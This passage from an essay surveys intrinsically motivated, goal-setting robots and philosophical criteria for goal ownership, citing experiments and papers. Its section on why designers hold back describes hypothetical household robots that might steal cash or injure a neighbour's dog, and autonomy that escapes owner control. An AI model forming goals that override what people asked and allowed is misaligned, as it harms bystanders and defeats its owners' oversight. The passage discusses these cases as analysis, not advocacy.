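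Here *q* is the probability that the guessing network assigns to the right number given the sensed state *s*, and π is the probability with which the agent chose its action *a*. The first term rewards the agent for behaving in a recognisably different way under each number. If *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the reward rises by about 2.1 (using natural logarithms). The second term rewards the agent for varying its actions.

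The researchers measured how well they could predict the direction of a turn from an agent's internal activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and how well they could do it from its movement alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The ratios in the last column follow from the published percentages:

| | From internal activity | From movement alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
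| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

DIAYN had the same ratio as the flies, but its turns were much easier to predict with either method than the flies' turns were. Never Give Up, which rewards novelty, came closer to the flies on both percentages. So DIAYN's lead depends partly on whether the ratio is the right thing to compare.

Other measures support this finding. The flies varied widely in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, and DIAYN's nine sessions came closer to that spread than any other method's. In the flies' brains, the difference in activity between the two sides correlated with turning speed (0.191), and their combined activity correlated with forward speed (0.429). Kutscher and colleagues found a pair of signals in the trained DIAYN agent with similar correlations (0.153 and 0.413), while the best pair in an untrained copy reached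 only 0.021 and 0.113. Nine of the twenty methods failed in a simpler way, producing either no turns or turns in only one direction.

These results show that an agent with no outside task can develop some measurable features of an animal's spontaneous movement, and that whether it does depends heavily on the choice of intrinsic reward. They don't show that flies compute anything like DIAYN's reward, since different rules can produce similar behaviour. Nor do they show that the agent decides what to do in any richer sense than other programs do. The varied turning came from nine skills within one trained agent, which the program selected at random, whereas the variation among flies is between individuals. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one strategy while the population as a whole covers more ground, but biologists would need to test this hypothesis.

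The comparison is also a poor test of how well learning progress works as a rule for development. Learning progress mainly changes what an agent practises as it improves. An agent that has stopped learning can't lose interest in anything, so a test on frozen agents could not have detected the kind of sequence that appeared on the play mat. The seven movements were also fixed, which the researchers name as a main limitation because it mostly restricted the agents to learning to walk about on a flat surface.

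### Does the robot only obey its curiosity program?

A critic could accept all these findings and still say that the AIBO bit the elephant ear because it was programmed to seek learning progress. On this view, it was still following an instruction, only less directly than a robot programmed to bite ears.

The usual reply is that a general rule determines the form of what a robot learns but not the content. A grandmother who gives a child money to buy any book he will learn from hasn't chosen the book. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity contains nothing about ears, mouths or voices, and the same rule led a simulated robot to study how its wheels changed its distance from a toy. Kaplan and Oudeyer's *Motivational principles for visual know-how development* describes another AIBO experiment, in which a robot with motivations independent of any task developed visual skills from scratch.

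Oudeyer and Kaplan use the term "progress niche" for a situation from which a particular learner can currently learn a lot. Whether a toy is a progress niche depends on the toy, the learner's body and what the learner has already done, and it stops being one when the learner has mastered it. So nobody could predict from the curiosity rule alone what will interest the robot at a given time.

I think the reply succeeds against the claim that the designers specified the biting, but they may have given the robot only two things to choose from. In the simpler version of the play mat experiment, two of the three sensors were there to detect a bite and a swinging toy, and the researchers had put out one toy to bite and one to bash. They could define a successful bite and a successful bash in advance. The robot learned things that weren't in its program, but its designers already knew them. Samuel's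 draughts program did better in this respect, because it found weights that Samuel didn't know.

The form of a curiosity rule also influences the content of what a robot learns. With the same body on the same table, an arm that seeks prediction error ends up listening to static, one that seeks learning progress tries each thing in turn, and one that seeks empowerment may never leave the bell. By choosing the rule, a designer therefore decides much of what the arm will learn, even without specifying the bell.

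The critic is still right about standards, because nothing the AIBO learned about ears and toys could change the reward it was built to seek. It chose actions for the learning progress it expected from them, and didn't represent a result such as a bitten ear as a goal. Oudeyer and colleagues listed the emergence of goals among the hardest open problems for their approach, and later researchers had robots choose goals instead of actions.

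## Can a robot set its own goals?

Unlike the AIBO on the play mat, an autotelic robot first chooses a result, such as having the ball in the far corner of the table, and then looks for movements that produce it. Most of the movements an arm can make touch nothing, so a robot that explores by trying out movements will spend much of its time moving its arm through empty air. Trying out results gives the robot a reason to go back to the few movements that shifted something.

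### How an autotelic robot practises

In the definition that Colas and colleagues use, a goal pairs a description of an outcome with a function that scores it. For a ball position, that function can be very simple:

$$R(s \mid z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z) < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, φ(*s*) is the part of it that the goal concerns, *z* is the target, *D* is the distance between φ(*s*) and *z*, and ε is the tolerance. For example, the target might be a point 40 cm from the left edge of the table and 20 cm from the front, with a tolerance of 3 cm. A ball that stops at 42 and 21 cm is about 2.2 cm off, so it counts as a success. A ball that stops at 45 and 20 cm is 5 cm off, so it does not count.

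The robot then repeats these steps:

1. It observes its surroundings.
2. It picks a goal from its goal space.
3. It acts according to a policy, a rule that takes both the sensor readings and the goal and returns the next action. The same readings can therefore lead to different movements when the goal is different.
4. It stores what happened and scores the result with the goal's own function.
5. It improves the policy. More advanced systems also revise their goal descriptions, their scoring functions and their rule for picking goals.

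Unlike an ordinary reward learner, an autotelic robot has access to its scoring function, so it can score an old attempt against a goal it wasn't pursuing at the time. If it shoots at the left corner and hits the right one, it can use that shot as an example of how to hit the right corner. Colas and colleagues say that this hindsight learning greatly reduces how much practice an agent needs.

Many of these robots favour goals they are getting better at reaching. This is learning progress again, measured by success instead of prediction. Suppose that over the past hour an arm's success rate has risen from 95 to 96 per cent for nearby targets and from 30 to 45 per cent for targets in the middle of the table, but has stayed at zero for the far edge. The arm will mostly practise reaching for the middle. If it improves enough to hit the far edge occasionally, its practice should shift there.

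Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016), which introduced the European project GOAL-Robots, defines a goal as an internal representation that an agent can activate when the thing represented is absent, and that then guides its attention, behaviour and learning. The AIBO lacked goals of this kind, but an arm aiming for the far corner while the ball is still in front of it meets the definition in a modest way.

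### A torso, two joysticks and a tennis ball

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2022), Forestier, Portelas and colleagues tried the method on a physical robot. A humanoid torso sat in front of two joysticks and explored with its left arm, which had four joints and a hook at the end. The left joystick controlled nothing, but the right one drove a small toy robot that could push a tennis ball around a sloping arena. If the ball rolled fast enough, a ring of lights came on. If the ball touched the edge, a sound played whose pitch depended on the ball's position.

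The robot could affect seven things, including its own hand, the light and the sound. Another eight were distractors, including two robots that moved at random and a toy out of reach. The program treated all fifteen the same way, so nothing in it marked a joystick as a tool.

Each object had its own goal space, the set of paths the object might follow during one movement of the arm. In each round the robot chose an object and then a random path for it. Four times out of five it chose the object based on its recent progress with each one, and otherwise at random. It then searched its memory for the movement whose result had come closest to the chosen path, altered that movement a little and tried it. It changed only what the arm did after the object began to move, so that it didn't forget how to reach a joystick while it experimented with what to do there. In a fifth of the rounds it made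 no alteration and used the result to measure its progress.

Forestier and colleagues compared this robot with five others that had the same body. Each figure below is the median percentage of an object's possible end positions that the robot had produced by the end of the run.

| How the robot chose | Runs | Right joystick | Ball | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with rising competence | 23 | 18 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
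| Objects at random | 16 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Objects in an order set by engineers | 12 | 17 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Always the ball | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Goals covering all objects at once | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random movements, no goals | 6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The robot whose only goals concerned the ball hardly ever moved it. It hadn't found the joystick that controlled the toy, so it learned no more from one failed attempt than from another. The robots that practised with other objects learned to move the ball in stages. Random arm movements shifted the left joystick about 2.9 per cent of the time, practising with the left joystick moved the right one 3.3 per cent of the time, and practising with the right joystick moved the toy 23 per cent of the time. So even an engineer who cares only about the ball gets better results by letting the robot pursue goals unrelated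 to the ball.

The percentages for the ball, light and sound are low, and they measure the range of results the robot produced, not whether it could repeat them on request. Forestier and colleagues tested agents on request in a version set in the video game Minecraft, where they asked trained agents to produce results drawn at random. The median agent that sought progress achieved 45 per cent of the pickaxe goals and 11 per cent of the mine cart goals. Many of the pickaxe goals it missed were impossible.

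Choosing goals by progress has a fairly modest benefit. A robot that chose objects at random did nearly as well with the ball, though clearly worse with the light and sound. In the Minecraft test, the advantage over random choice was significant for the pickaxe but not for the cart. A robot with one combined goal space achieved almost nothing. Giving each object a separate goal space therefore made a much larger difference than choosing goals by progress, but the researchers had divided the robot's world into objects themselves.

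### Who draws up the menu?

In an earlier version of the paper, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) state that the engineer provides the representation of the goal spaces, and they assume that the robot already has a perceptual system that can see and track objects. The torso could choose a path for the ball that nobody had assigned, but only from within the goal spaces that the engineers had defined.

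Suppose a robot arm's goals are the positions of a ball on a 10 by 10 grid. It can choose any of the 100 goals without being assigned one, and may master most of them in an order nobody planned. But it can't choose "ring the bell", because its goals are defined only by the ball's position. If a bell stands on one of the squares, the arm will ring it every time it sends the ball there, but will record only where the ball went. If someone moves the bell, the arm will keep sending the ball to the old square and counting this as a success, even though the bell no longer rings.

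To have ringing as a goal, the arm needs a way to represent sound. If its engineers add a signal for whether the bell is ringing, and give that signal a separate goal space, the arm gains two goals, ringing and silence, for a total of 102. If every goal instead has to specify both the ball and the sound, there are 200. The torso experiment suggests that the arm would learn more from the 102 goals.

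A goal space can also include goals that the robot can't achieve. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer describe a wheeled robot that might aim to move a ball by 100 units in each direction, when the ball can move only within a 10 by 10 square. No one assigned the robot this goal, but it is impossible, and the robot can discover that only by failing to improve. Novelty alone is therefore a poor measure of goal-setting, because a random number generator could produce an endless list of new but impossible goals.

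The wheeled robot's goals are more elaborate than positions. It scores each attempt as follows:

$$R_g = \alpha\, e^{-\lVert d_g - d_1 \rVert^2} + \beta\, d_2 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\, e^{-d_3^2}$$

In this formula, *d*₁ is how the ball moved, *d*<sub>*g*</sub> is the target movement the robot chose for it, *d*₂ is the robot's smallest distance from a wall, and *d*₃ is the energy it used. The robot also chooses α and β. With α at 0 and β at 1, its only goal is to keep away from the walls. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, it moves the ball while saving energy and ignores the walls.

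A robot that picks its own weights, α and β, does so by a further rule, such as learning progress. That rule stays the same, even though the robot seems to be choosing its own standard for ranking outcomes. The robot also can't add a fourth term, such as one for quietness, just as Samuel's draughts program couldn't add to his list of terms.

Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals autotelic. They identify four things an agent might learn about goals: how to describe them, which descriptions count as possible goals, which goal to pick now, and how to score success. Simple autotelic agents learn only which goal to pick, and their designers supply the rest, so the term covers robots with very different amounts of goal autonomy.

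The term "autotelic" can even apply to a program whose makers never mentioned goals. At the start of each training episode, Agent57 sets a number that balances the task's reward against a curiosity reward. Colas and colleagues point out that if we call this number a goal, and treat the component that sets it as part of the agent, Agent57 counts as autotelic. Redescribing the program this way doesn't change it. When someone says a robot "sets its own goals", it therefore helps to ask which of the four things it learned.

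### Goals from pictures and sentences

Designers can let a robot learn its own goal descriptions from what it sees, rather than listing the goals by hand. They can train a generative model on what the robot's camera has recorded. The model learns to compress images into a few numbers and to turn such numbers back into images, so any suitable set of numbers describes a scene that the robot could try to bring about. After enough practice, one of the numbers might track a ball's position from left to right, although nobody had defined that quantity. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) adds social guidance by letting the learner observe another agent.

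With this method, the robot not only picks goals but also starts to learn what they can be about. Its designers still decide which signals it learns from. A model trained only on silent pictures can't describe a bell's ringing unless the bell visibly shakes. The robot may also learn useless descriptions. If a shadow crosses the table every afternoon, a program trained to reproduce the picture accurately is likely to represent the shadow, and the robot could waste a lot of practice trying to move it.

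Language allows for more abstract goals. An image specifies a whole scene, whereas a sentence such as "grow any blue object" leaves nearly everything open. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) presents IMAGINE, a program that forms its own goals as sentences. It starts with no goals, so it feeds its policy random numbers instead. After each attempt, a partner describes what happened. The program adds these descriptions to its list of known goals and uses them to train a scoring function that checks whether a sentence is true of a situation. It then composes new sentences from those on the list and adds them to its possible goals.

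If an arm's partner has said "the cup is in the box", "the ball is in the box" and "the cup is on the shelf", the arm could compose "the ball is on the shelf" and try to make it true. With ten objects and ten places, the arm could compose 100 such goals after hearing its partner use each word a few times. Sequences would add many more: if the grid robot could represent "this square after that one", it could form 9,900 ordered pairs from its 100 goals.

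In a simulated playground, IMAGINE agents that composed their own goals explored more than agents that didn't, and coped better with instructions they had not practised. However, as Colas and colleagues explain, the measure of exploration counted only kinds of interaction that the experimenters considered interesting. An agent would have got no credit for doing something the experimenters hadn't thought of.

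The scoring function is the weak point of composed goals. No partner has ever described the ball on the shelf, so the program has to work out from other sentences what would count as success. If it gets this wrong, it will practise the wrong thing and record a success each time. Its vocabulary also comes from the partner. In Cariani's terms, it can form new words but not new letters, so if nobody mentions ringing, it can't make ringing a goal by combining sentences it has heard.

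In *What if*, Rolf and Crook propose a different source of new goals. A robot that has learned how valuable various situations are could estimate the value of situations it has never been in, and adopt the best of them as a goal. For example, a household robot that has noticed its owner likes cakes might predict that a cake would please the owner, and set out to bake one. They contrast this with planning programs, which break a goal into sub-goals but stay within the design because a person supplied the original goal. The proposal is speculative, and the robot would need to be able to represent a cake, though nobody would have to give it the goal of baking one.

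### Testing robots on tasks nobody announced

If a robot chooses its own goals, researchers can't evaluate it simply by checking whether it achieved a goal they set. The Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning (REAL) competition uses much the same two-phase method as Baldassarre and colleagues.

According to *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019), the robot is a simulated arm with a camera and a gripper. In the "intrinsic" phase it plays with objects, with no outside goal or reward. In the "extrinsic" phase the organisers show it arrangements of the objects and score how well it can recreate them. *REAL-X* (2020) explains that the intrinsic phase is very long and that the rules forbid guiding the robot with rewards, tasks or goals. This prevents entrants from training the robot on the test.

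The same paper presents the organisers' own control programs, which performed well on several versions of the test, including some with fewer of the initial simplifications. This shows that a robot can prepare itself for tasks it hasn't been told about. A similar result from outsiders would be stronger evidence, because the organisers knew the test better than anyone.

Even a good score would not show that the robot's goals were original. The tasks all involve arranging objects, so a robot that practised only that would be ideally prepared. A robot that spent the intrinsic phase learning to tap out rhythms on the table might have gone further beyond its specification, but it would score very badly.

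The GOAL-Robots project aimed at a similar use. In its planned final demonstration, a robot would look at tidy shelves and then restore them after somebody had mixed everything up. The robot sets its own goals while it practises, so that it can carry out a person's goals later. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* compares the two phases to childhood and adulthood, though adults also choose some of their own tasks.

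### What is left for people to set

This division of labour fits a ladder of autonomy that van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) set out in *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on how to develop open-ended learning robots ethically. In outline, it looks like this:

| Level | What people set | What the robot works out |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned tasks | The task | How to carry it out |
| Sub-goals | The task, and general rules for dividing it up | The steps, and the skills for each |
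| Open-ended learning | The "meta-task" of learning as much as possible | Which goals to pursue and which skills to build |

They argue that robots on the lowest level have rules precise enough to determine the content of what the robots do. Robots that generate sub-goals have constraints so general that only the form of their behaviour is determined, so they decide for themselves what to aim for. The torso with the joysticks belongs on the top level, because its designers told it to improve and let it choose what to improve at.

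Even the top level still has an entry in the "people" column. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The torso aimed for particular paths of the ball because practising them brought progress, so none of them was a final goal. Van Lier and colleagues write in a footnote that setting final goals belongs to "human or full autonomy, which is not at issue here". In another footnote, they call it a remote possibility that a robot might choose its own objectives, or override those it was given, during a delegated task. Their argument does not depend on this possibility.

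They also say that even open-ended learning is far from what most applications need, because companies build robots for particular purposes. They expect its methods to be useful when the task is vague or the surroundings keep changing.

### Why designers hold back

Designers have good reasons not to give a robot more freedom than this. Somebody who buys a robotic lawnmower wants short grass, and will return a mower that does something else instead. Riegler argues in *The paradox of autonomy* that a robot's autonomy conflicts in principle with its owner's control. Engineers want service robots to be more autonomous because homes and people are unpredictable, but he thinks a truly autonomous machine would be impossible to instruct.

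Riegler argues that a designer cares about a machine's output, such as a mown lawn, whereas an animal acts to control its input. It drinks until it no longer senses thirst, and its visible behaviour is a side effect. A machine organised the same way would act to keep its internal variables within their limits. An instruction would be one more disturbance, which might trigger a change in the machine but could not specify which change. Riegler concludes that people will eventually be unable to interact with such systems "since their goals will be completely independent of ours".

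Riegler considers domestication as a possible solution. People have domesticated only 14 of 148 candidate mammal species, because an animal has to meet several conditions at once. It must, for instance, breed in captivity, have a pleasant disposition, not panic easily, and live in hierarchies that a human can join. Robots share no evolutionary history with us, so he thinks they might meet none of these conditions. He even says that cats aren't domesticated, because they don't obey commands. But people have long kept cats to catch mice, which suggests that a creature can be useful without taking instructions.

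Riegler's argument moves too quickly from controlling one's own input to having independent goals. His own example of control is a thermostat, which acts only to keep its reading near a set temperature. A person chooses that temperature, and the thermostat heats the house as intended. A robot with drives could be just as useful if people chose the right drives for it. The conflict he describes arises only if the robot can also change which variables it keeps steady and at what level. His conclusion is then plausible, because the robot would be useful only while its changes happened to suit its owner.

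Robots could cause trouble without going that far. Rolf and Crook imagine sending a household robot to fetch cash from a machine at the bank. At home it could take any object its owner wanted, so it may have no concept of possession and might not rule out stealing the money. In another of their examples, a robot notices that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner, and injures the dog while trying to keep it quiet. Each robot has formed a new goal without changing its standard, which is to please its owner. Rolf and Crook stress that they are discussing such robots, not recommending that anyone build them.

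Van Lier and colleagues accept that some incidents will happen whatever designers do. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft.

### Turning a request into drives

Researchers have recently tried to let robots choose their own goals while tying those goals to what a person wants. In the scheme of Baldassarre and colleagues, designers build needs into a robot and users give it missions. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, to turn a request in everyday language into missions and drives.

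Their system works in three stages. One language model discusses the request with the user and rewrites it as an exact description, and the user decides when the description is right. The robot has a built-in "alignment need" that pushes it to keep asking until then. Another model breaks the description into missions, each with a weight for its importance. A third writes a drive for each mission, as a formula that equals zero only when the mission is complete. For a request to arrange apples by colour, the drive for having the red apple on the right-hand side of the table was:

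$$D = \max(0,\; 0.5 - x_{\text{red}})$$

Here *x* is the apple's position from left to right, and 0.5 is the middle of the table. The drive is 0.3 when the apple is at 0.2, and zero once the apple is past the middle. Another drive is zero only when the robot is holding the red apple, and the green apple has a similar pair of drives. The four drives can't all be zero at once, because the hand can't hold both apples. When the robot puts the red apple down in the right place, its drive to hold that apple goes up again. The model had given the later missions larger weights, which favours going on to the green apple over picking up the red one again.

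Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the dialogue on three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 vague requests for each, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and measured how close the system's description came in meaning to one they had written, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. After the user answered the system's questions, the scores were consistently high for all three tasks. Showing the system a picture of the intended result barely changed the final score, but reduced the average number of rounds of questions from 4.5 to 3.

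An expert then judged the missions and found them valid much more often when a user had clarified the request. The researchers therefore tested the drives only on clarified requests, but the drives for the stacking task were still invalid in 6 of 15 cases. They traced most failures to descriptions that remained ambiguous. An ambiguous description often produced different drives each time they ran the system, so a robot could treat such differences as a sign that it should ask another question.

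In the final experiment, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently finished in three or four steps. This was close to the minimum, and fewer steps than a robot guided only by novelty needed.

These results support the claim that ordinary requests can become working drives, at least for simple tasks on a table. We learn less from them about goal-setting, because the language model had already done most of it. A mission such as "red apple on the right side" describes a state to bring about, which is already a goal in Colas and colleagues' sense. The language model wrote the mission at a person's request, and the robot only had to find the actions. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues intend the robot to discover its own goals and skills under the guidance of its drives, but a job that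 takes three or four steps leaves it little to discover. It would be more informative to give the robot a broad purpose, such as keeping a kitchen usable, and see whether it adopts goals that neither the user nor the language model has mentioned.

The robot starts to rank outcomes by whether the apples are sorted, a standard its designers never specified. But it acquires this standard under the guidance of a built-in one, the alignment need, as with the missions that Baldassarre and colleagues describe.

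## What would make a goal the robot's own?

Even when a robot picks a goal without help, such as ringing a bell, the goal may still be someone else's, just as a courier who chooses her own route is still carrying somebody else's parcel. Researchers have not agreed on how to decide whose goal it is. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) noted that there seemed to be no accepted definition of autonomy in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in machines.

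The rival criteria are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a robot is in a room with a charger, a ball and a bell. Its engineers gave it a drive to recharge whenever its battery falls below 30 per cent. The rest of the time it seeks learning progress and chooses its own goals. One afternoon it adopts the goal of ringing the bell by rolling the ball at it, but breaks off to recharge when its battery reaches 29 per cent. The engineers planned the recharging but did not anticipate the goal of ringing the bell.

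### Making one's own rules

In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, Smithers (1997) complained that roboticists used "autonomous" so loosely that they had lost a useful concept. In biology, law and ethics, the word means making one's own laws. Smithers contrasted this with self-regulation, which only requires following a rule, whoever made it, as a thermostat does.

By this criterion, charging is not the robot's own goal, because the robot is keeping to a limit that its engineers set. The bell is a less clear case. The robot has worked out for itself that the ball should come in from the left and that a gentle push isn't enough, so it has made some of the rules it follows. But it made all of them by following a rule it didn't make, which is to seek learning progress. In Turing's comparison with the American constitution, the robot can pass laws but can't amend the constitution. If autonomy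 requires being able to change that underlying rule, the robot isn't autonomous, but people might not be either, since nobody decides to find pain unpleasant.

Smithers thought robots would need to make their own laws to cope with the places where people live, which have a stable layout but keep presenting unfamiliar situations. Later robots give some reason to doubt this, because a robot with a fixed reward can learn to handle objects its designers never mentioned.

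Luc Steels also connected autonomy with making one's own rules. In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), he added a biological condition, relating a system's intelligence to whether its behaviour helps to maintain the system. Charging clearly helps to maintain the robot, but ringing the bell does so only if the practice happens to improve something useful, such as the robot's steering.

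Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, argued that autonomy comes in degrees. She started from two intuitions that seem to conflict. A creature that only reacts to its surroundings seems to have little autonomy, but so does a robot that follows a plan someone has stored in it. She reconciled them by distinguishing three dimensions:

- how far a creature's past experience shapes its responses, as opposed to its present surroundings alone;
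- how far the mechanisms that control it developed within it, as opposed to someone imposing them;
- how far it can reflect on those mechanisms or selectively change them.

One of Boden's examples is Boids, a program in which simulated birds keep their distance from other objects, match their neighbours' average velocity and move towards the centre of the group. The flock parts around an obstacle and then closes up, although none of the rules describes a flock. She therefore counts flocking as emergent behaviour, even though a programmer wrote the rules that produce it.

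The robot's goal of charging scores poorly on all three dimensions. Its goal of ringing the bell scores much higher on the first, because an identical robot with a different past might have ignored the bell. It scores fairly well on the second, because the robot's predictions and skills developed through practice, though its reward did not. It scores poorly on the third, because the robot can revise how it rolls the ball but can't evaluate whether learning progress is worth seeking.

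Boden's account is useful for describing how much control a robot has over its behaviour, but it doesn't settle whose goal the robot is pursuing. For example, a good butler would score highly on all three dimensions, but when he organises a dinner party, he is still pursuing his employer's goal.

### Acting from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, look instead at where a robot's goals come from. In their hierarchy everything is an object, some objects are agents, and some agents are autonomous. With *G* for a set of goals and *M* for a set of motivations, the definitions are:

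$$\text{agent} = \text{object} + G, \quad G \neq \varnothing$$

$$\text{autonomous agent} = \text{agent} + M, \quad M \neq \varnothing$$

Luck and d'Inverno define an agent as something with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent as an agent that also has at least one motivation. An agent's goal can belong to someone else. For example, they count a coffee cup as an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it is serving that person's purpose.

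The cup gets its goal from the person drinking the coffee. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno argue that these agents generate goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead to goals but do not describe any particular state of the world. For example, greed is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

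They imagine a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat. In *Autonomy*, a later chapter, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe say that motivations can be innate. They also treat autonomy as all or nothing, because an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. An agent that needs help to reach a goal it has generated is still just as autonomous.

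Under this criterion, both goals in the example are the robot's own, since charging comes from its hunger and the bell from its curiosity. But the criterion seems too generous. Luck and d'Inverno define the factory robot's "achievement" as fitting tyres to cars on a production line. If we apply their argument about the chain and trace that goal to its source, we reach the car manufacturer. The manufacturer is still the one who wanted the tyres fitted, even if we call that wish a motivation of the robot.

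Curiosity is a better case of a robot having its own goal, because nobody wanted the bell to ring. The engineers did program the curiosity, but our hunger came from evolution and we still call it ours. In arguments about manipulation, philosophers debate whether it matters who or what gave an agent its drives.

### Keeping the body stable

In 2005, the philosopher Pim Haselager proposed a criterion for owning a goal that doesn't require choosing it. According to *Autonomy* (2007), a commentary on his paper, he wanted to narrow the gap between the roboticists' task autonomy and the philosophers' goal autonomy. He suggested that a robot owns its goals when they "arise out of the ongoing attempt" of its body and control system to maintain homeostasis. By this criterion, a robot that regulates its energy has a goal of its own even though it isn't free to ignore that goal, just as a thirsty person's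 wish for water is her own even though she didn't choose to be thirsty.

By Haselager's criterion, the robot owns the goal of charging even though its engineers wrote it. It would own the goal of ringing the bell, which they never imagined, only if playing with the bell also helped keep its body stable. This reverses the order given by Boden's dimensions. Anyone who thinks the clearest sign of a robot's own goals is that nobody specified them must either reject Haselager's criterion or accept that a goal's origin and its ownership are different things.

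Robots that meet the criterion for energy have existed for decades. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (Steels, 1995) describes small robots that could recharge their batteries by sliding into a charging station. They were built from Lego, a microprocessor and about a dozen sensors. Haselager thought engineers could go further by letting an evolutionary process design the behaviour, or the body and controller together, so that the programmer decided less.

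It isn't obvious why a full battery should matter to a robot. If the battery runs out, the robot stops, and it works as before once someone recharges it.

### The enactive argument

Enactive theories hold that a mind arises from the activity by which a living body keeps itself going in its surroundings. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, apply this idea to robots, and Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, also require a system to produce and sustain the organisation that makes things matter to it. The argument against present robots can be set out as follows:

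1. A goal is a system's own only if reaching it or missing it is good or bad for the system itself, and not just for its user.
2. Things can be good or bad for a system itself only if its existence depends on its own activity.
3. Its existence depends on its own activity only if its processes produce and sustain one another, and would run down if separated.
4. No present robot is organised in this way. People design it, build it and mend it, and it remains intact when they switch it off.
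5. Therefore, no present robot has goals of its own.

Di Paolo and Iizuka spell out the third premise. Let *S* be the set of processes that make up a system. The system is "operationally closed" if every process in it depends on at least one other:

$$\forall p \in S \;\; \exists q \in S, \; q \neq p : \; q \text{ helps to make } p \text{ possible}$$

They also require the system to be precarious, meaning that each of its processes would tend to run down without the rest of the network. A living cell meets both conditions. Its chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals those reactions need.

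The robot in the example meets them in a small way. The battery powers the controller, the controller steers the wheels, and the wheels take the robot to the charger, which refills the battery. Each step depends on another, and they all stop if the loop breaks. But the loop never makes a new wheel or replaces a worn battery. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that if a designer has fully specified a system's identity and the system can't regenerate its own constitution, then however adaptive it is, it can only follow the laws in its design. The goals of such a system are extrinsic to it.

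They also say that autonomy can exist at levels above metabolism, including social interaction, and might not require a robot to build its own body. That makes it harder for them to dismiss the charging loop. The best reason to dismiss it is that the robot has very little to lose by failing, since the loop can stop for a year and start again with a new battery, whereas a cell that has stopped for a year is dead.

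Haselager's criterion faces a further difficulty. Di Paolo and Iizuka reject the idea that an agent's behaviour either responds to its surroundings or serves internal demands such as drives, because in both cases the agent is only obeying. On their view, a robot acting on its battery drive would therefore also be only obeying. A component that picks goals and passes them to the rest of an autotelic robot seems open to the same objection.

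Di Paolo and Iizuka tested a version of this idea in simulation, with an agent that could give itself instructions. They concluded that autonomy can't be treated as a function that some part of a system performs. In their alternative model, the agent's preferences and its low-level activity constrained each other, and its connections reorganised themselves to keep that activity stable. They say that neither model came close to being autonomous.

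They also point out that people don't always go straight from one goal to the next. Someone puts down the page she is reading, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, sees how overgrown the garden is and goes out to work in it. Between reading and gardening, she was open to whatever turned up. The robot with the bell has no such interval, because its program picks another goal as soon as it finishes with one.

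The enactive argument doesn't rule out an artificial system with its own goals. Di Paolo and Iizuka think designers would have to create conditions in which an identity could form itself, instead of specifying it.

### Fooling the battery sensor

The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* suggests another way to tell whether a need is a system's own. It argues that the parts of a genuine mind must constitute the mind's goals, not merely serve them, and that such goals are harder to "spoof".

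Suppose someone rewires the robot's battery sensor so that it always reads 90 per cent. The robot will keep playing until its battery runs out. Its motors will weaken as the battery drains, but this won't send it to the charger. A person who took a drug that removed her hunger would still have many other signs that something was wrong, such as becoming cold, tired and weak as her tissues ran short of food.

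Walter's tortoise did better than this robot in one respect, because it had no battery sensor to fool. Its "hunger" was a direct effect of the falling voltage. If that counts as a step towards owning a goal, Walter took it in about 1949, partly by accident.

### Marking one's own work

The curious robot measures its own success, so its standards can seem to be its own too. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish measuring one's own success from having one's own standards, and they compare how far several kinds of AI have got.

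A system trained on labelled examples can't determine whether its answer is right until someone supplies the label. A planning program can check whether it has met the conditions people specified. A control system continuously measures its distance from a target, as the robot does with its battery. A reinforcement learner, which learns from reward, can also evaluate an action by its later results. In all these cases, the criterion for success comes from outside the system.

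Rafiee and Sutton say that intrinsic motivation and methods for discovering goals go further, because they fix the standards of success less rigidly in advance. But they conclude that full enactive autonomy, in which the standards arise from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized". The robot in the example is like a pupil who can mark her own homework without the teacher in the room, but still uses the teacher's answer sheet to decide what is right.

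Rafiee and Sutton's conclusion is only as precise as the idea of self-maintenance it relies on. They ask whether self-maintenance in a machine should refer to the state of its battery, the integrity of its hardware or its learned competence, and they leave the answer to future work. The example robot already maintains itself if battery state is enough, but not if it must also keep its hardware in order, because it can't fix a loose wheel.

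### Uses that nobody listed

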